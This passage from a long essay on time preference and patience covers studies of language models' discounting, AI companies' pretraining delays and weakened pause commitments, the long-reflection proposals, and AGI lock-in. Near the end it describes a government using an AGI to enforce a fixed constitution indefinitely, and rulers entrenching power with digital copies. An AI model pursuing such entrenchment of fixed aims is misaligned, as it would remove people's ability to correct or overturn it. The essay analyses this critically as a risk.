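The two larger models usually preferred to wait, while the other two mostly picked whichever option came second. Mazeika and colleagues found evidence that models sometimes choose by position because they are indifferent and the question forces a choice. Whether or not that explains these answers, an average of 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5 would be misleading. The consistent answers do not show much patience either, because anyone who discounts at less than about 18% a year would wait for $100,000 rather than take $20,000.

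Asking a model to write out its reasoning can also change its choice. When asked to reason in writing, the small Qwen model chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and one of its answers cited possible inflation. When the researchers told a larger version to answer as a heroin patient, it chose the later reward in 22 of the 27 questions and wrote about supporting its recovery. Some models do not discount in an orderly way. For most models in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), willingness to wait did not rise steadily with the reward and fall with the delay.

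In early tests, Goli and Singh found GPT models more patient in German and Mandarin, which mark the future tense weakly, than in languages that mark it strongly. Mazeika and colleagues later compared GPT-4o's general preferences in seven languages and found them very similar, but that comparison was not specifically about time.

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models under various roles and instructions, including the role of finance minister, the most relevant to public policy. Two models that reason before answering, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini, chose later rewards as finance ministers and earlier ones in a national disaster. Only these two responded strongly to a plain instruction to be future-oriented or present-oriented, and GPT-4o became less patient when told to focus on the future. The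 rewards were about 20 cents and the delays a few weeks, so the experiment provides little evidence of how a model would handle a national budget.

Telling those models that they lived in Iran, the United States or Europe made no clear difference. But *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) found that the compensation five models recommended for a user's extra waiting varied systematically by country. An international body that used one model everywhere might therefore apply different standards to different populations without deciding to.

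### From a questionnaire to a public fund

These choices are weak evidence of how a model would act for an institution. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that most studies record what models say they prefer when their choices have no consequences. A model that picks $1,000 now over $1,030 in a year may have learned that banks pay more than 3%, which tells us nothing about how it would weigh the wellbeing of people in 2150. The beneficiary in these tests is also usually the model itself, an imaginary person or a living user.

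A model may also advise differently from how it chooses for itself. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4's attitude to losses differed between playing a person of a certain age and advising one. *EconEvals* (2025) avoids part of this problem by asking models to choose for a user between $100 now and another sum up to five years later. A test closer to the work of running a public fund would give a model control of simulated savings for several decades, with ministers asking for more money in every recession.

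However, an institution need not accept a model's default. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) further trained a model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its later choices closely matched the target. Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed the small Qwen model's internal activity while it was running, which raised the odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4. The same methods might produce an adviser with a δ of zero, but the next minister could retrain or replace it as easily as the White House replaced its 2% rate.

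*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) uses a language model to estimate how a policy would affect a voter in several future periods. The researchers, rather than the model, decide how patient to be by setting the weight of each period. A ministry using this method could publish the weights it gives to each period, as the British Treasury publishes its discount rates, and people could argue about them without examining the model.

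### A six-week delay

AI companies also have to weigh present gains against later risks. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of building a model. No incident had prompted the delay. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explained that Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

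Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop later ones. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026).

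Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay to AI progress as a whole may be much shorter, because rivals can continue almost as before.

The delay does not show that Anthropic gives great weight to the far future, because a fairly impatient company that was seriously worried about an accident would also wait six weeks. Suppose advanced AI would bring a constant benefit forever. Postponing it by six weeks reduces its present value by about 0.012% at a discount rate of 0.1%, and by about 0.6% at 5%. A planner using the lower rate would accept the delay if it reduced the chance of losing the whole benefit by at least one in 8,700, while a planner using the higher rate would require a reduction of about one in 170.

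### Proposals to slow down together

In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which said that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). OpenAI responded that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This response fits the theory of commitment, in which even impatient people readily accept restraint that begins later. Also in July, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

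An agreement between companies would remove some of the disadvantage of waiting alone. But in the pool experiments by Hauser and colleagues, voting almost never saved the pool when two of the five members could ignore the result. A limit that bound American companies but not Chinese ones would have the same weakness. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months, so American companies could not keep to such a limit for long without losing their lead.

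### What became of earlier promises

When AI companies have waited, they have usually delayed releasing a finished model while continuing to build the next one. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019. Anthropic finished its first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for research until the following year. By then, according to the company, the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. Competitors' releases had removed much of the reason to wait.

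Formal promises to stop development have been less durable. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic partly followed the policy in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed the security standard to exclude some threats from its own employees.

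In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what others did. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The original promise had lasted 29 months, about twice as long as the American 2% discount rate. Nine months after dropping it, Anthropic delayed pretraining at its own discretion. As with Norway's guideline, restraint was possible without a binding rule, but the executives who chose the delay can end it whenever they choose.

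OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 barred further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI revised the framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI had made a stronger promise in its 2018 charter, which said that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. OpenAI has not announced that it is doing this for anyone, and because the company judges whether a rival qualifies, an outsider could hardly show that it had broken the promise.

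### Trusts and foundations

Anthropic and OpenAI have each given some power to people who are supposed to look beyond profit. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, have no financial stake in the company and can elect a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. Their appointments include Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025. These appointments show that the trust functions, but not whether its directors would hold back a profitable model against management's wishes. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

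OpenAI's nonprofit board overruled its management once, in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors behind the dismissal were leaving the board. The board had not presented the dismissal as a decision to slow down, so this was not a direct test of patience. It did show that legal control gives a board little power if the staff can take their skills to a competitor.

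In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. Under the restructuring completed that October, the OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the company and the right to appoint its directors, and a safety committee can stop a release. OpenAI had originally capped investors' returns, but they now hold ordinary shares with no cap. The outcome resembles that of Alaska's Permanent Fund, where outside law protected the principal while politicians fought over the income.

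The foundation has had its present powers for little more than a year, and Anthropic's trust is three years old. Even the 2018 charter is only a third as old as Norway's spending rule.

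## The long reflection: the proposals and whether the record carries over

In November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks. Advocates of a long reflection have centuries in mind, and sometimes a million years. They also want to postpone much more, namely any step that humanity could never take back.

### What the proposals would postpone

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill popularized the idea. *What is existential security*, a forum post about Ord's plan, describes three stages. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. It then undertakes the long reflection, and only after that sets out to achieve its potential. The first stage is essential because even a small constant risk adds up. At 0.1% a year, the figure in the Stern Review, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000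 years and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000.

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces two interviews in which MacAskill described the reflection. He imagined perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable before anyone settled other stars or built civilisation in one direction. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet took slavery for granted. People today are probably making mistakes as bad, and if they spread across the galaxy now, they would take those mistakes with them.

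During the long reflection, MacAskill wanted people to end poverty, learn more about the world and become better at cooperating, since these are good on almost any moral view. AI systems could offer arguments, but people would make the judgements, perhaps handing over authority gradually. Society should not tell an AI system to work out what is right and then do it.

MacAskill also considered dividing the universe among everyone alive, at roughly a thousand galaxies each, and letting people trade. This is Millner and Heal's solution for the twins, applied to the universe. It avoids endless joint decisions, but someone would have to enforce the division, and if there is a right answer about what to value, many owners might fail to find it.

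More recent proposals from Forethought, a research organisation where MacAskill works, are shorter and more specific. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) treats the long reflection as one version of a broader goal, a society on track for a near-best future even if nobody yet knows what that future is. The proposals respond to the danger of lock-in, in which an event greatly narrows what can happen afterwards. Extinction is the obvious example, but *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that values, institutions and the distribution of power can also become locked in.

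Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests delaying large-scale mining and settlement in space, making new laws expire unless legislators renew them, and slowing the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. For example, a space treaty could take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's, so that countries could sign it without giving anything up at the time. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* proposes that the leading country pause frontier AI development for one month and extend the pause if necessary.

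| Proposal | What people would postpone | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's long reflection | Choosing among visions of humanity's future | Centuries or more |
| MacAskill's long reflection | Settling the stars, fixing values, letting AI decide what is right | Many centuries to a million years |
| Forethought's limits on space | Large-scale use of resources beyond Earth | Until countries agree on rules |
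| Forethought's expiring laws | Permanent decisions on matters such as the rights of AI systems | About 20 years at a time |
| Forethought's renewable pause | Frontier AI development | One month at a time |

The longer figures come from casual remarks rather than estimates of how long moral philosophy takes. *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) is the best-known attack on the proposal, and a bibliography entry for the essay lists suggested lengths from "centuries (or more)" to a million years. MacAskill settled on "many centuries" in *What We Owe the Future*, which Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*.

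### What waiting would cost

Because the universe is expanding, some galaxies move permanently out of reach every year. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, estimates that humanity loses about one five-billionth of its potential this way each year. Waiting 10,000 years would therefore lose 0.0002% of that potential, and waiting a million years would lose 0.02%.

The possible gain is much larger. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, suggests that if humanity survives, the future will probably be less than a tenth as good as it could be. If reflection raised that share from 10% to 12.5%, the benefit would equal that of removing a 20% chance of extinction. Reflection would need to improve the expected future by only one part in 500,000 to justify a wait of 10,000 years.

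This arithmetic depends on a rate of pure time preference (δ) of exactly zero. With a δ of 0.1%, a benefit delayed by 10,000 years keeps only one part in 22,000 of its value. A zero δ is compatible with Stern's 0.1%, because Ord's first stage would remove most of the extinction risk behind that figure. But the plan requires a lower discount rate than even the American radiation standard, whose looser limit for later people is equivalent to a discount of about 0.02% a year. At that rate, a benefit would lose 86% of its value over 10,000 years.

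Ord's figure covers lost galaxies but not losses to people alive during the wait. MacAskill imagined that humanity would already have far better technology when the reflection began, so those people could live very well. But a pause in AI development might delay cures for diseases that are killing people now. Forethought's shorter pauses could therefore do more harm per year to people alive at the time than the long reflection would.

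### Whether anyone could run a long reflection

The economist Robin Hanson objects that irreversible change is normal. Ordinary choices about work, family and technology add up within decades to changes that no one could practically undo. Hanson argues that preventing such changes for centuries would require a world government with far more intrusive powers than preventing nuclear war would. That government's officials would have little reason ever to declare the reflection finished.

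*Long reflection*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes a related objection to Hanson and to Felix Stocker's essay *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. The objection is that people could not begin a reflection without first making the kind of decisions it is supposed to postpone, such as who will enforce its rules. The entry adds that the plan's first two stages may conflict, because a state that watched everyone closely enough to prevent a home-made plague would be safer but might make a freer society unreachable.

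Hanson's objection is very strong against a freeze on all irreversible change but much weaker against a ban on a single, visible act, such as launching settlers to other stars. A narrow ban would let fashions, families and most laws change as they do now. But it would also leave open many routes to lock-in, so it would provide less of the protection that made the long reflection attractive.

Lukas Gloor, whose article MichaelA quotes, doubts that a long reflection would help where help is most needed. If careful, open-minded people control the future, they have already avoided most of the terrible outcomes. He thinks the greater danger is that events will pass a point of no return before such people are in charge.

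### Patience about money and patience about decisions

The historical record contains two kinds of patience. One is patience about spending, which means consuming less now so that later people have more. The other is patience about irreversible decisions. People delay these until they understand them better, which may require no saving.

A country could easily have a long reflection without a near-zero discount rate, or the reverse. A government that spent all its oil money and discounted at 5% might still respect a ban on settling the stars, because nobody alive wanted to go. A δ of zero supports reflection only when combined with doubt about one's own values, because a planner who gave the distant future full weight and felt certain about what was valuable would want to start settling at once to avoid losing galaxies.

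Nearly all the institutions in the historical record, from treasuries to nuclear funds, are tests of patience about spending. Mistakes about how much to save can often be reversed, as when New Zealand resumed its pension contributions after eight years. Fund raids during banking crises and Norway's long restraint are therefore both weak evidence about whether the politicians involved would keep a ban on seizing other planets.

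Climate policy tests both kinds of patience, since cutting emissions costs money now and prevents some changes that nobody could reverse. The closest match to a long reflection is the American plan to delay sealing Yucca Mountain, but the repository never opened. Governments left spent fuel in surface casks instead, which postponed an irreversible step for decades, but they used little of that time to think about it. The same could happen in a long reflection.

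The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is a better example than any fund. Its signatories set aside their disputes over who owned the continent, and a later agreement banned mining. The treaty lasted through the rest of the Cold War, and both agreements are still in force. However, no country has had a cheap way to extract Antarctic minerals, so each government gave up little of immediate value. Space resources have long been too expensive to extract as well, but cheaper rockets are changing that.

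### Rivals who do not wait

Norway can be patient alone because it loses nothing if its neighbours spend their oil money, but a ban on settling space fails if one capable country or company breaks it. Suppose ten countries are able to break the ban, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so in any year. The ban would have a 90% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years.

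The reward for breaking the ban first could be permanent. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) considers the possibility that star systems will be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever arrives first could keep them indefinitely. Small spacecraft could reach every star system in the Milky Way, and galaxies beyond it, using the energy the sun produces in minutes or hours. A November 2026 podcast episode in Forethought's *ForeWord* discusses nearer advantages, including scarce orbital slots, and the possibility that SpaceX will give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity.

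AI development presents a similar problem. If either the United States or China slowed down, the other could go faster. But Forethought thinks the leaders of both countries would prefer a slower intelligence explosion, because they could lose power if the economy doubled every six months. Spies would also probably notice if either side broke an agreement. Anyone who dislikes risk would prefer a guaranteed 80% of the gains to an 80% chance of all of them.

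This hope depends on countries dealing with each other repeatedly. If China broke an agreement to limit new power stations, the United States could resume building its own a month later, and because both governments know this, each has a reason to comply. But retaliation is useless against a rival that has already taken the star systems. Cooperation is therefore harder to sustain on irreversible decisions, which the long reflection is meant for, than on decisions that countries can still reverse.

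### Fast growth and the discount rate

Very fast growth would weaken the case for saving even among people with no impatience. With δ at zero, μ at 1.25 and growth of 10% a year, the Ramsey rule gives:

r = 0 + 1.25 × 10% = 12.5%

At that rate, £1 million due in 100 years is worth about £8 today. After a century of such growth, people would be nearly 14,000 times as rich, so a planner who counted their wellbeing in full would still save almost nothing for them. If consumption doubled every six months, a pound a year from now would be worth only 18p today.

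How long the growth lasts matters as much as how fast it is. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses a century of technological progress in a decade. If growth ran at 10% for ten years and then fell to 1.5%, £1 million due in 100 years would be worth about £58,000 today, compared with £156,000 if growth had been 1.5% throughout. A short burst reduces the present value of all later benefits by about the same proportion, whereas permanent fast growth reduces it more the later the benefit arrives.

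But the growth term applies only to extra money, and a permanent tyranny would make rich people miserable too. A planner who set δ at zero and expected 10% growth should therefore spend freely but still refuse to rush irreversible decisions. High growth weakens the case for saving as Norway does much more than it weakens the case for MacAskill's long reflection.

Faster growth raises the cost of any pause that holds back the growth itself. If people put off 10% growth for a year, they will be about 9% poorer in each later year for as long as that growth would have continued. Putting off 1.5% growth for a year would leave them only about 1.5% poorer. Voters would notice the larger sacrifice, and firms would have more to gain by evading the pause.

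Interest rates could also rise before any of this growth arrived. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that people will save less if they expect AI either to make them rich or to kill them, so lenders would demand more interest. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would add about five percentage points to the rate a lender required, because no one would be left to collect the debt if extinction occurred.

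In June 2026 the real yield on 30-year British government bonds was about 2.2%, so bond investors did not seem to expect decades of 10% growth. They may have been wrong, or may have doubted that ordinary people would share the gains. If real yields rose to 12%, every treasury with a 2% or 3% appraisal rate would face a much harder test than any in its history. Its officials would be approving flood defences that returned 2% or 3% when repaying debt would save 12%.

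Fear of extinction affects the two kinds of patience in opposite ways. Someone who expects a disaster has less reason to build up a fund for 2100, but more reason to wait if slowing down would make the disaster less likely.

### Machines, long lives and abundance

The most important reason to expect more patience is that AI systems might carry out a fixed mandate for a very long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue this in *AGI and Lock-in*, a report on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Forethought summarises how a dominant government could use AGI to preserve a constitution.

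The government would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then give the AGI power over the courts, police and army, or build all military and police robots to obey the same constitution. Copies in many places would protect the system against accidents. Because the AGI might change as it learned, the government would keep the original and periodically reload it to check that its successors still had the same aims. Forethought compares this to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant in the American constitution. Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty, if each could verify what the other's machines would do.

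An AGI trustee could remain the same for as long as its hardware could be replaced. That would remove the main cause of failure under the theory of dynamic inconsistency, which is that later generations can reconsider the plan. Franklin's trusts passed through dozens of managers, any of whom could have lost interest.

Nobody has built anything like what the proposal describes, and it depends on engineers learning to read and fix an AI system's aims far more reliably than they can today. Some current models give different answers about waiting when a questioner swaps the order of two options, an inconsistency that would disqualify a human trustee. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and listed it among the weakest parts of his series arguing that this century may be the most important. He had relied partly on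 informal notes by Riedel, who later developed the argument with Finnveden and Shulman.

Longer lives could make even selfish people patient, because someone who expects to live for a thousand years has a strong selfish reason to care about 2200. But rulers would live longer too. Forethought imagines Stalin surviving indefinitely as a digital copy and filling the army and the Politburo with more copies of himself. It also quotes the physicist Max Planck's observation that science advances as older generations die off. If morality advances in the same way, people who live forever might hold back the moral insights they are waiting for.

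Abundance would make restraint easier. With a μ of 1.25, giving up a tenth of their income would reduce the wellbeing of people 100 times as rich as us by only about a third as much as it would reduce ours. Norway's experience partly supports this, because growth made its spending rule easier to keep, though Norwegians also came to depend on the money. In space, abundance would also give people more to gain by abandoning restraint, since the sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth.

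Better forecasts would help in a more limited way, by reducing the waste of resources on speculative dangers that Nordhaus feared and by helping politicians see which decisions were truly irreversible. But if AI systems could predict what people would conclude after 10,000 years of debate, many people would see no reason to hold it. Forethought accepts that deliberation might take only months if people trusted AI advisers, and thousands of years if they insisted on doing the thinking themselves.

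### How to hold a wait in place without fixing the answer

Any mechanism that would keep an institution patient would also preserve its founders' other beliefs. If a government in 1800 had built an AGI to enforce its constitution until humanity had finished thinking about ethics, the government would have decided who could take part, and might well have excluded women and slaves. The AGI would then have enforced that exclusion, keeping out the people most likely to improve the debate.

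Forethought's list of features of a good intermediate society includes keeping many futures possible and making the arrangements that do this stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. A founder has to decide which rules to make this stable, and that choice will also last.

One compromise is to fix as little as possible. Forethought suggests a clause in new space laws that would forbid anyone from claiming resources beyond the solar system without international agreement. The clause would leave open what people should eventually do there. Alaska's constitution takes a similarly narrow approach, protecting only the principal of the oil fund. But Alaskan voters can amend their constitution, and a mistake in an AI-enforced ban that no one could amend would be far more dangerous.

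Another compromise is to make rules expire. Thomas Jefferson thought that every law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. According to Forethought, countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary. Expiry would also ease the worry in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* that a space treaty written now could be worse than one written later with advanced AI.

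But when a ban expires, whoever is impatient at that moment can act. If a ban on space settlement lapsed after 20 years, those who wanted to settle would only need to block its renewal. An expiry clause is safe for a rule that permits something, such as a licence to mine asteroids, because the permission ends if countries cannot agree to renew it. For a rule that forbids an irreversible act, it would be safer to require a review every 20 years and keep the ban in force until countries agreed on a replacement.

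Forethought's renewable pause faces the same difficulty. A one-month pause renewed every month would need 119 renewals to reach ten years. If each renewal had a 95% chance of success, the pause would have about a 0.2% chance of lasting that long. If each term were twice as long as the one before, the pause would need only six renewals, and the chance would rise to 74%. Longer terms raise the chance because they take decisions away from the people who would otherwise have made them.

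A government could entrench itself in the same way. Forethought describes rulers who secure their power for 10 years, use those years to secure another 20, and then another 40. It calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and suggests that some group may already be able to achieve it. The first few steps of a reflection and of a dictatorship might look alike from outside, because both would begin with a temporary pause, emergency powers to enforce it and a promise to reconsider. The clearest difference would be whether people who disagreed with the founders could still speak, organise and win the next vote on extending the pause.
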